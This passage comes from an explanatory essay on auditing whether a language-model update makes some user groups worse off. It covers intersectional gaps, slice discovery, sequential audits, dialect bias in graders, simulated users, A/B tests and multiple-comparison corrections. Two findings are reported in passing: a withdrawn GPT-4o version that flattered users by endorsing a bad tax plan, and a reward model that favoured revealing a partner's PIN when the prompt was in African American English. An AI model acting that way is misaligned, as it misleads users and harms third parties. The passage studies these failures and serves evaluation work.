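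Checking one attribute at a time takes much less work, but it can completely miss disparities between groups defined by combinations of attributes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). They imagine a classifier that accepts all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. With equal numbers in all four groups, it accepts half of men, half of women, half of Black people and half of white people. Separate checks on race and gender would find no disparity, even though the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man.

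An update can divide its gains in the same way. In this invented example, the four groups are again of equal size and the figures are group gains in points:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black users | +6 | −4 | +1 |
| White users | −4 | +6 | +1 |
| All users | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A report that broke out race and gender separately would show four groups each gaining 1 point, although half of all users lose 4 points. Real cases are less symmetrical. The Gender Shades study, described by Barocas and colleagues, found that three commercial systems that classify gender from faces made more errors for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall.

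Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated combination of attributes takes an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, even for simple kinds of group. Ordinary machine learning methods often work anyway, and the researchers used them successfully on a dataset with 18 protected attributes.

Nobody can demand fairness for every possible group, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it made mistakes about. Likewise, almost any update gives some people worse answers, and those people could be counted as a group. The requirement makes sense only for groups that someone can define without looking at the results.

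### Searching for groups nobody listed

Slice discovery methods search test results for groups, or slices, where a model does badly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes an early one, Slice Finder, which searches data with named attributes, starting with slices defined by one attribute and moving on to combinations. It reports a slice if the model's errors are much worse there than on the rest of the data and the difference is statistically significant after adjusting for the number of slices tried.

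Chung and colleagues examined a model that predicts income from census data. Its average loss, a penalty that is greatest for confident mistakes, was 0.33 for people whose education ended with high school and 0.56 for people with doctorates. Few developers would have thought to list people with doctorates as an at-risk group. To compare two models, they suggest subtracting the old model's loss from the new model's on each example, then searching the differences for groups where the new model does worse.

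Chatbot conversations don't come with named attributes. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches ordinary text for differences between two language models. It represents each word by 768 numbers that capture its context, along with the probability each model gave it. A small neural network picks out recurring patterns, and another language model describes the ones where the two probabilities differ most. The method found differences even between models with nearly identical average scores, for example in how well they predicted certain formatting. But these patterns are kinds of text rather than groups of people, and a model that predicts the next word better doesn't necessarily give more useful answers.

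In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) test updates to bug-fixing AI systems slice by slice. An update fails if it does worse than the old version on any slice. They choose slices on which the old version mostly succeeded or mostly failed, then run a few tasks from each on the new version to decide which slices to test first. This saves money, but it could make an update look worse than it is. If some of the old version's successes were luck, it would score lower in a second run on the slices where it had mostly succeeded, and so would an equally good new version. A fair comparison therefore needs fresh runs of both versions.

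More generally, the worst group found in a search probably looks bad partly by chance. Suppose two models are equally good for everyone, and a developer compares them on 200 separate groups with 50 questions each. If the models disagree on 12% of questions, as they did for group B in the earlier paired comparison, the worst group will typically show a loss of around 13 points, even though its expected loss on fresh questions is zero.

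In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how often such discoveries hold up. They showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs that an object detector had trouble with and asked them to describe the problem in words. They checked 136 of these descriptions on a new sample of matching photographs. A description counted as correct if the detector was at least 20 points less accurate on the matching photographs than on the same type of object in general.

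| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino, a slice discovery method | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, a slice discovery method | 49% |
| Random sample of errors | 35% |

Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a slice were no more likely to be correct than other descriptions. This can happen because the methods look for errors. A slice might contain twenty giraffes behind fences that the detector missed, even if it finds most giraffes behind fences. Students also interpreted the same slice differently, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot.

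*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a check for language models. The check splits the test questions in two and looks for patterns of error in the first half. It then repeats the search after shuffling the labels that mark each question's properties, to see how large a pattern chance can produce. Patterns that stand out from the shuffled ones are tested on the second half, where they must have the same direction and a size of at least 10 points.

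The check confirmed six patterns in a set of 160 questions that the researchers had designed to contain one pattern. It confirmed nothing on their samples from two public benchmarks, even though a slice discovery method called SliceLine had found groups with high error rates in both. Those groups may still be real, because in simulations with samples of this size, the check confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time.

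To confirm a group in new text, someone also has to work out which examples belong to it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by having an algorithm choose which examples a person should label. For several types of mistake in detecting toxic comments, the method reached competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the labels.

### An audit that chooses its next question

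Splitting the data requires more graded answers, which is expensive when an expert has to grade each one. Developers often grade 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on the results so far. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way. Someone who recalculates the p-value after every answer will eventually get one below 5%, even if nothing is wrong.

In May 2026, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) published a test that does allow it, in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. "Anytime-valid" means that the auditor can stop at any point without raising the risk of a false alarm above the chosen level. The audit needs a minimum acceptable accuracy, *q*, and a minimum group prevalence, ε, which was 5% of inputs in the experiments. A group at least that large with accuracy below *q* is a "failure mode". There are two null hypotheses:

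- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. If the auditor rejects it, the model fails the audit.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that the search will settle on a failure mode within a budget of *m* questions. If the auditor rejects it, the model passes this particular audit.

The evidence against the model builds up like winnings from a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a group that looks weak, draws a random question from it and bets that the model will answer incorrectly. Suppose *q* is 85% and the auditor bets as if the group's accuracy were 65%. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.35/0.15 = 2.33, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.65/0.85 = 0.76. If the true accuracy is 85%, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.15 × 2.33 + 0.85 × 0.76 = 1. If the true accuracy is higher, the stake shrinks on average.

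A gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. So if the stake reaches 20, the auditor can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, however they chose the questions and whenever they stop. In this example, six wrong answers out of twelve would be enough, because they bring the stake to about 32. Zhou and colleagues also offer versions that adjust the odds as results come in, or spread the stake over different starting points in case the auditor needs time to find the weak group.

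A second stake, which grows when the model answers correctly, starts at question *m*. If it reaches 20 first, the model passes. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test for passing the model can be useful before question *m*, because the auditor might be about to find a failure mode. The two null hypotheses can't both be true, so testing them together needs no correction for multiple testing.

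In the experiments, the auditor was a program that predicted from each question's text whether the model would answer correctly, and updated its predictions after each answer. The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions with simulated results. In some versions the model was weak at chemistry, and in one it had no failure mode. The program found the weakness much more often than auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance, and those auditors frequently passed models that had a failure mode. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could finish in as few as 15 to 25 questions.

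The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories and fell below the 83% threshold in 11 of them. The program learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given each question's category. A third experiment, with simulated results for photographs of birds, showed similar trends.

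A pass rules out failure modes only if the auditor would eventually find any that existed, and Zhou and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from a weak auditor. A fail can show that some group falls below *q* without identifying the worst group.

The bigger problem for an update is that the audit compares one model with a fixed threshold. If *q* is 85%, a group whose accuracy falls from 97% to 86% doesn't count as a failure mode. To compare two models, the auditor would have to ask both of them each question and record a difference *D*, which is −1 if only the old model is right (a negative flip), +1 if only the new model is right and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis would be that the average of *D* is at least −δ in every group above the minimum size.

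The original bets assume an answer is either right or wrong, so they don't fit this. Instead, the auditor can multiply the stake by 1 − λ(*D* + δ) after each question, choosing λ beforehand between 0 and 1/(1 + δ). Under the null hypothesis the stake can't grow on average, so the limit of 20 still works. With δ at 2 points and λ at 0.5, a negative flip multiplies the stake by 1.49, a positive flip by 0.49 and a tie by 0.99.

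Ties give almost no information about which model is better, so this test is slower. If the models differ on group B as they did in the paired comparison, with 10 negative flips and 2 positive ones per 100 questions, even an auditor who tested only B from the start would need roughly 180 questions to reach 20. The auditor would also have to search for places where the new model is worse than the old one, and these may not be the places where the new model is weakest.

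Finally, the auditor would need a narrower definition of a group. Zhou and colleagues allow any large enough set of inputs, so the objection from Kearns and colleagues applies again. Suppose each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. With ε at 5% and δ at 2 points, negative flips on more than 0.1% of questions would make the null hypothesis false, because a group could consist of all those questions plus enough ties to reach the minimum size. Nearly every update would fail, so the auditor should bet only on groups from a list or rule fixed in advance, such as all combinations of language, task and expertise.

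## How to measure whether one group is better off

The group gain is the difference in how well two models handle everything a group would send them. Nobody can observe it directly, so developers estimate it from benchmarks, ratings by people in the group, conversations with simulated users or live experiments. Benchmarks are the cheapest and the easiest to repeat. Live experiments involve real users with real problems, but they expose those users to a model that may be worse, and they record what people do rather than whether the answers were right.

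### Benchmarks for one group

A developer can sort a benchmark's questions by the group they concern, or rewrite them in a group's language or dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) takes the second approach, with multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English, including African American, Chicano and Singaporean English. The content stays the same, so a reliable drop in score comes from the wording.

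The questions in a translated test aren't ones the group asked. MGSM, a widely used mathematics test, consists of 250 English school problems translated into ten other languages. The German version of one problem still gives the price of a glass in US dollars. A new model could improve on all 250 German problems while getting worse at what German speakers want from it.

Translating a benchmark also adds mistakes. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that translation errors are associated with lower scores even after controlling for whether the model could answer the English original. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of MILU, a benchmark for Indian languages. The audit removed 525 rows because of translation defects and repaired another 482.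 The paper also reports that a correctly formatted benchmark can still contain unanswerable questions.

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google, 2025) found translation errors in MGSM, even though humans had translated it. The English version of one problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, while the German version asks how many are. The program that reads the final number from each answer also misread "2.000", which is how two thousand may be written in French and German, and couldn't handle Bengali numerals. GPT-5 originally scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. After the researchers fixed both the questions and the program, it scored 99.6% and 98.4%.

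Errors like these matter less when evaluating an update if they hurt both models equally. In Peter and colleagues' Bengali results, one kind of error hurt both models equally and another did not. The two models are different sizes of Google's Gemma 3 rather than an old model and its replacement, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Bengali test | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
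| Original questions, original program | 74.0% | 45.2% | −28.8 |
| Corrected questions only | 70.4% | 44.0% | −26.4 |
| Corrected program only | 80.8% | 86.4% | +5.6 |
| Both corrected | 85.6% | 91.2% | +5.6 |

With the corrected program, the faulty questions lowered each model's score by 4.8 points, so they did not affect the difference between the models. On the original questions, the faulty program lowered the 12B model's score by 6.8 points and the 27B model's by 41.2, apparently because the 27B model used Bengali numerals more often. Someone replacing the 12B model with the 27B model would have reported a loss of almost 29 points for Bengali speakers instead of a gain of about 6.

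### Graders that mark down a dialect

A program can check a number but can't mark an essay or a piece of advice, so developers often use another language model for that. Its marks can depend on how a text is written. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, changed the style of 180 student answers without changing whether they were correct. Phrasing typical of non-native speakers lowered essay marks by roughly 0.9 to 1.35 points, even though the graders had instructions not to penalise style. Marks for mathematics and programming barely changed.

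Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English and repeated the test. Every model picked the better answer less often than before, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model preferred the answer that refused when a prompt in standard English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred the answer that gave the PIN away when the same prompt was in African American English.

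It's less clear that these graders are biased against the dialect itself. All 17 scored standard English higher than the converted text. On pairs of texts written by people, however, six scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. So unnatural sentences may explain some of the apparent bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) argues that artificial dialect makes the problem look smaller than it is. Its test starts from real African American English, and all six language models tested tended to continue in standard English. Given this disagreement, I would trust only tests that use text from actual speakers.

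A grader's bias distorts a group's measured gain only if it changes the two models' average scores by different amounts. Suppose a grader scores answers out of ten and takes one point off every answer in African American English. If both models write 20% of their answers in that dialect, each loses 0.2 points on average and the measured gain is still correct. But if the new model matches its users' dialect and writes 50% of its answers in it, while the old model stays at 20%, the new model loses 0.5 points and a true gain of 0.2 points looks like a loss of 0.1.

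The error can also favour the new model. Mire and colleagues found that reward models steer conversations towards standard English even when the prompt is in African American English. A developer who trains the new model with one such reward model and grades it with another could record a gain for users who write in African American English mainly because the new model had stopped answering in their dialect. Some of them might prefer that, but the developer can't tell from the grader's score whether they do.

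### Ratings by members of the group

People in a group can judge whether an answer is clear and useful to them, which an outsider may get wrong. The developer can show them answers from the old and updated models in random order, without saying which is which.

Human ratings can differ widely from automatic scores. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. The benchmark passes an agent if it leaves the company's database in exactly the expected state. Participants rated whether the task had succeeded, how efficient the agent was, whether they would use it again and several other qualities. Their ratings were largely unrelated to the automatic result. The automatic check doesn't distinguish, for instance, between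 an agent that completes a request and one that correctly refuses because company policy forbids it.

A customer can leave happy after the agent has booked the wrong flight, so ratings aren't simply a better measure than accuracy. Satisfaction can rise while accuracy falls, and this is more likely with agreeable models. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, for example, would have pleased a user with a bad tax plan by agreeing with it. If an update lowers a group's accuracy from 70% to 62% and raises the share who are satisfied from 75% to 80%, a developer who looked only at ratings would report a five-point gain and miss the eight-point drop in accuracy.

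The risk that users will rate a wrong answer highly probably varies between groups. A programmer finds out quickly that code doesn't run, but a patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together may never learn that the answer was wrong. So ratings from groups that can't check the answers deserve the least trust, and an expert should check a sample of those answers for accuracy. If the ratings and the expert's findings disagree, the developer should report both.

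### Simulated users

Recruiting enough people from every group is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks have a language model play the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for different groups. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both the customer and the agent. They chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, so the success rate with simulated users was 50% by design.

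Next, people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of the tasks, with the same agent and automatic scoring. The American participants described themselves as either white speakers of standard American English or Black speakers of African American English, and fell into three age groups. Each group had about 40 people, except that there were only 22 African American English speakers aged 55 and over.

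The researchers also calculated a calibration error, which measures how badly simulated users predict results with real ones. It is

Σᵢ wᵢ |sᵢ(human) − sᵢ(simulated)|,

where sᵢ is the agent's success rate on tasks at difficulty level i and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

| Age of American participants | Success, standard American English | Success, African American English | Calibration error, standard American English (points) | Calibration error, African American English (points) |
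|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

On average, the simulated users estimated the success rate almost correctly for speakers of standard American English but overestimated it by about 11 points for speakers of African American English. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of standard American English as for speakers of African American English. Among people aged 55 and over, they were about 3.5 times as high, though that figure is rough because the sample was small. Participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. The agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and these differences were not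 statistically significant. The calibration errors were 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 points, respectively.

The study can't separate dialect from other differences between its white and Black participants. It also used GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. Current agents are far better, so these success rates are out of date, and the gaps may be too.

Some of the calibration error comes from the design. Real users succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at tasks that simulated users had failed five times out of five. Simulated users would probably have succeeded at some of those tasks on a sixth run, so the true difference is smaller than 30.8 points. But every group had the same tasks and the same simulated results, so this doesn't explain why the error was so much larger for speakers of African American English.

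The simulated customers also used polite phrases in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for real people, and asked about twice as many questions. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone in 62% of those with real people and 40% of those with simulated customers. Real people misunderstand instructions or follow only some of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 simulators with their human participants and likewise found that simulators give all their information at the start, are too cooperative and rarely object when the agent makes a mistake, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users.

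### Testing an update on simulated users

Suppose simulated users overstate the old model's success with group g by b_old(g) and the new model's by b_new(g). The measured gain is then

Δ(g) + b_new(g) − b_old(g).

If the two errors are equal, the measured gain is right, even if the simulation is unrealistic. Seshadri and colleagues used only one agent, so their results don't show how often the errors are equal.

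A simulator's errors are likely to be unequal, which can hide a loss. If 40% of a group's real requests are vague, and an update gains 4 points on clear requests but loses 10 on vague ones, the group loses 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 points on average. A simulator that makes only clear requests would show a gain of 4 points. Simulation is particularly unsuitable for testing updates that change how a model handles confusion, missing details or complaints, because simulators are worst at imitating those.

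The developer should at least use the same simulator for both models. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate on the full set of 115 shop tasks varied from 67.0% to 75.9%, which is a bigger difference than many updates make.

Telling the simulator to act like a member of the group does not reliably reduce calibration error. When the researchers gave it Indian names and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. The equivalent change raised the error by 8.6 points for Kenya and made little difference for Nigeria. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for speakers of African American English by 4.9 points but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of standard American English.

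I think simulated users are still useful for testing an update, because they can find failures cheaply. But before using them to claim that a group is no worse off, the developer should check that the simulated gain roughly matches the real gain when some people from that group try both models on a sample of the same tasks.

### Live experiments

In an A/B test, the group gain is the average outcome for group members who got the new model minus the average for those who got the old one. Random assignment makes the two sets of people comparable. The company has to keep counting people who stop using the product, or the results would leave out the users who suffered most.

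LinkedIn, the professional social network, has published the most detailed account among the sources here of using such tests to look beyond the average. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, measured whether each product change made members' activity more or less equal. They used the Atkinson index, which economists developed for incomes. For n members with activity levels x₁, …, xₙ and ε ≠ 1, it is

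A = 1 − [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / [(1/n) Σ xᵢ],

where ε expresses how much the company dislikes inequality. If two members visit 1 and 9 times a week and ε is 0.5, the index is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. This means that the company would give up 20% of visits to have the rest divided equally. To choose ε, LinkedIn's researchers proposed asking decision-makers how many visits they would sacrifice for a more equal split.

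The index can reveal uneven effects without anyone listing groups in advance. LinkedIn applied it to thousands of experiments and found that changes with no average effect often affected some members. In one case, a team promoted a feature without hurting the rest of the site on average, but inequality rose and the company eventually cancelled the change. Improvements to speed and reliability tended to help the least active members most, perhaps because those members had slower phones and connections.

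But like the Gini index, it can improve even when nobody gains. If the member who visits 9 times a week cuts back to 4, the index falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Inequality similarly fell when LinkedIn bundled notifications together, because the change mostly affected the most active members. The index is useful for detecting that an update has uneven effects, but someone still has to find out who lost.

LinkedIn's follow-up paper, *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022), describes a system that first checks whether a change moves chosen groups, such as men and women, closer to equal activity or further from it. If an experiment raises an alert, the system uses a method called a causal tree to split members into cohorts that responded differently, then estimates each cohort's effect again on separate data. This method often finds no reliable split.

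They applied it to a 2021 LinkedIn programme of more than 100 experiments. LinkedIn had kept 2% of members out of every experiment so it could measure the combined effect. In late October and early November, the programme raised job views and page views overall, but among previously inactive members it increased men's visits and reduced women's. By January, after LinkedIn had introduced all the changes, this difference had shrunk and was no longer clear.

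An AI developer could create a group like the 2% group by keeping a random sample of users on an older model for several updates. This would catch small losses that add up, although those users would also miss any improvements. The late change in LinkedIn's results is also a reason not to judge an update on its first two weeks.

Choosing the outcome to measure is harder. LinkedIn could reasonably treat visits as a sign of value, but a chatbot user who sends more messages may be getting more done or may be asking the same question again. A falling renewal rate is more worrying, but it takes months to appear and doesn't show what went wrong.

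### Why groups score differently under one model

Even a perfectly measured score needs careful interpretation. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the best possible model can score differently across groups because the groups' data differ. They consider models that predict a yes-or-no outcome Y, such as whether a patient has a disease, from information X. They draw causal graphs, in which arrows show what influences what, for several ways in which groups can differ. The four simplest are:

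| Pattern | Causal direction | What differs between groups | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X affects Y | How common each X is | The chance of Y for a given X |
| Outcome shift | X affects Y | The chance of Y for a given X | How common each X is |
| Label shift | Y affects X | How common Y is | How X looks for a given Y |
| Presentation shift | Y affects X | How X looks for a given Y | How common Y is |

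Making the best possible predictions doesn't guarantee equal scores in any of these situations. Under covariate shift, for example, suppose even the best model gets 5% of clear cases and 40% of borderline cases wrong. If 20% of group A's cases and half of group B's are borderline, the model's error rate is 12% for A and 22.5% for B, even though it predicts every case as well as possible.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation to investigate such gaps. The evaluator picks a variable V that might explain the gap, such as whether a case is borderline, and gives each case in the whole population a weight proportional to P(group g | V). The weighted population then has the same mix of V as group g. The statistic is

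T(g) = score for group g − score for the weighted population.

In the example, when the population is weighted to match B, half of its cases are borderline. Its error rate is therefore also 22.5%, so T(B) is zero and the mix of cases explains the whole gap.

The right V depends on the causal graph. It is X under covariate shift, and it is Y under label shift if the model doesn't use group membership. The researchers tried the method on Californian census records. When the model predicted who earns over $50,000, differences in X explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups. They explained less of the gap when it predicted who has public health insurance. In that task, the model also did better for nearly all groups if it knew a person's race or ethnicity.

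A zero doesn't mean the model is good, though. If the developer had trained the model on too few borderline cases, it might get 60% of them wrong instead of 40%. B would suffer most, but T(B) would still be zero.

Selection bias, where the data leave out some people more than others, is harder to deal with. If inclusion depends only on X or the group, the best model that uses both is still the best for everyone. This is no longer true if inclusion depends on the outcome and the group. In one simulation, the data include 80% of people without the outcome, but only 50% of people with it in one group and 25% in the other. For people whose true risk is 50%, a model that fit these data perfectly would predict 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. Its predictions would look accurate on any test set collected the same way.

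### Which warnings still apply to an update

Pfohl and colleagues don't compare an old model with a new one. If both models answer the same inputs, their first warning largely goes away. Write U*(g) for the best score that any model could get for group g. Then

Δ(g) = [U*(g) − U_old(g)] − [U*(g) − U_new(g)],

and U*(g) cancels. Group B's borderline cases are just as hard for the old model as for the new one. If B's score really falls, the new model is worse for B on those inputs, whatever explains the gap between B and A.

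Comparing accuracy gains between groups can be misleading. A group whose accuracy is already 98% can gain at most 2 points, so a small gain doesn't mean that the developer neglected that group.

Weighted evaluation remains useful for explaining a loss. Suppose B loses 8 points, and the developer weights all users' questions to match B's mix of tasks. If the weighted population loses 7 points, the new model is mostly worse at the tasks B asks for. If it gains 2 points, the new model handles B's own requests worse, perhaps because of their dialect. The developer would fix these two problems differently.

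Wrong reference answers usually distort a comparison between models less than they distort a single score. If a fraction e of the yes-or-no answers in the key are wrong at random, the measured gain is (1 − 2e) times the true gain Δ(g). With 10% wrong, a 5-point loss is measured as a 4-point loss. This holds only if the mistakes are unrelated to the models' answers, which was far from true for the program that couldn't read Bengali numerals.

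Selection bias remains in full whenever the update helps with some questions and hurts with others. For the Spanish speakers who asked everyday and legal questions, a different mix of the two turned a gain into a loss. If legal questions are 25% of what they ask but half of the test, the developer can correct the bias by weighting each legal question by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and each everyday question by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. This works only if the developer knows the real mix and the test includes every kind of question that matters.

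Comparing two models also creates a selection problem, because the old model may have influenced which questions are in the test. If the developer collects questions from complaints, the old model has failed most of them. The test then includes the failures that the new model fixes but leaves out the questions that only the new model gets wrong. Usage logs can have the opposite bias. People may have stopped asking the kinds of questions the old model answered badly, so the logs contain too many of the questions it answers well. A developer could reduce both problems by asking people in the group, including those who have stopped using the product, what they would like help with.

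## Testing the claim for all groups at once

An update may have harmed some groups even if a developer measures the gain for each of 20 groups and finds no statistically significant loss in any of them. A test that is too small will usually fail to detect harm even when there is some.

### Two null hypotheses

A significance test can provide evidence against its null hypothesis but never for it. What a developer can claim therefore depends on the null hypothesis they start from:

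- To prove that some group lost, start from the hypothesis that none did: Δ(g) ≥ 0 for every group.
- To prove that no group lost as much as the margin δ, start from the hypothesis that at least one did: Δ(g) ≤ −δ for some group.

People often test for losses, find no significant ones, and conclude that no group got worse. Suppose a group's true score falls by 3 points, and the old and new models disagree on 10% of its questions. A test at the 5% level will miss this loss more than 80% of the time with 50 questions, but almost never with 5,000. Approving an update whenever the test finds no significant loss therefore gives developers a reason to use fewer questions.

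The mistake appears in the research literature too. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a method for checking whether one model's performance differs between groups. If the test doesn't reject the hypothesis of no difference, they issue a "certificate of fairness", which almost any model would receive if the audit were small enough.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use one procedure to flag groups that a model serves badly and a stricter one to certify groups that it serves adequately, because they consider wrongly certifying a group worse than wrongly flagging one.

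### Looking for groups that lost

For a single group, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a paired test based on McNemar's 1947 test. It uses only the questions that exactly one model got right. If the models are equally good, either is equally likely to be the one that got each of these questions right, as in a coin toss. The test is one-sided, so only losses count as evidence. In the earlier paired example, group B had 10 questions that only the old model got right and 2 that only the new model got right. The chance of at least 10 heads in 12 tosses is 79/4,096, so the p-value is 0.019.

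If B is the only group tested, that is fairly strong evidence. It is much weaker if B is the worst of 20. With 20 independent groups, no true change in any of them and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The chance that at least one group would produce a p-value as low as B's could be as high as 32%.

There are three common ways to correct for this. Suppose 20 groups have the following p-values for a loss, in order: 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0027, 0.0110, 0.0120, 0.031, 0.044, 0.09, 0.16, 0.22, 0.29, 0.36, 0.43, 0.51, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.97. Seven are below 0.05.

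- Bonferroni's method divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it flags groups with p-values of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025.
- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and flags the groups before it.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/20. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that group and every group before it.

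| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | All three |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 | All three |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 | Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.0110 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
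| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 | None |
| 7 | 0.044 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 | 0.0175 | None |

The other 13 p-values are far above every limit. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the fourth group even though its p-value exceeds its limit, because the fifth group's p-value is within its limit.

Bonferroni and Holm keep the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false alarm, at or below 5%, even if the groups overlap. Holm never flags fewer groups than Bonferroni, so it is usually the better choice, although matching confidence intervals are easier to calculate for Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence.

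The right method depends on what happens after an alarm. If an engineer will look at a sample of answers from each flagged group, a few false alarms do little harm and Benjamini-Hochberg makes sense. Cherian and Candès made that choice when they audited COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They checked 58 groups for false positive rates more than 5 points above average, and allowed an expected 10% of the flags to be false. If a single alarm will stop a release, Holm is more suitable.

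A developer who also wants to announce which groups gained runs 40 one-sided tests instead of 20. Heller and Solari (2023) explain in *Simultaneous directional inference* that the first limit then falls to 0.05/40 in the simplest version of Holm's method.

Corrections for multiple comparisons make it even less safe to assume that no group lost just because no loss was significant. Suppose all 20 groups lose 2 points, the models disagree on 10% of questions, and the developer asks 200 questions per group. With Bonferroni's correction, the developer will find no significant loss in any group more than half the time. Adding more groups would make the correction stricter and each loss harder to detect.

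### Combining evidence from several groups

A developer can also test all the groups together. This can detect losses too small to stand out in any one group, although it doesn't necessarily identify which groups lost.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from different benchmarks, and these methods would work equally well for separate groups. The first pools all the questions, which works best if the losses are widespread. The second takes the benchmark with the most significant loss and simulates coin tosses to see how often chance alone would produce a loss as extreme. The third, Fisher's method, combines the separate p-values.

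Pooling has the same weakness as an average, since gains in one place cancel losses in another. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights. Its pooled accuracy was 0.11 points lower than the original's, which was not significant (p = 0.21), but the test of the largest loss gave p = 0.014. This could be a false alarm, since they tested 17 variants, but the pooled test alone would have missed the possible loss.

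Medical statisticians have a test for treatments that help some patients and harm others, which they call a qualitative interaction. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published it in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that all the groups' effects are zero or positive, or all are zero or negative. For each group, divide the estimated gain by its standard error and square the result. Add these squares separately for the groups that gained (Q⁺) and the groups that lost (Q⁻), and let Q be the smaller total. For K groups, the p-value is

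Σₕ C(K−1, h) (½)^(K−1) P(χ²ₕ > Q), for h = 1, …, K−1,

where C(K−1, h) is the number of ways of choosing h items from K−1, and χ²ₕ is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom. Held, in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, gives the formula as a few lines of code.

Gail and Simon's example was a trial of two drug combinations in 1,260 breast cancer patients. The table shows the difference between the treatments in the share of patients alive and disease-free after three years.

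| Age and progesterone receptor level | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
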